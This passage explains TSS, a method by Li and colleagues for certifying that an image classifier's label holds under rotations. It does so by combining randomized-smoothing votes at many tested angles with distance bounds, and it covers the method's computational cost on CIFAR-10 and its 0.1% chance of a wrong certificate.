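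TSS, the method of Li and colleagues, closes this gap. It uses only the vote over pixel noise, and runs it on copies of the picture rotated by several hundred different angles. At each angle, the vote guarantees the label for every picture within some distance R in pixel space. TSS must then prove that every rotation in the range produces a picture closer than R to one of the tested copies. It measures the distances at a finer set of angles and adds a limit on how much they can change in between, much as in the margin example. Checking these finer angles adds little computation because it doesn't require running the network.

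The guarantee still takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues give an example with 556 tested angles. Each vote can use up to 10,000 noisy copies, so certifying one picture could take more than five million runs of the network. In practice it takes far fewer, because the program stops each vote as soon as the result is clear. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the program estimates the vote shares from a sample. The guarantee applies only to the classifier that votes, not to the network inside it.
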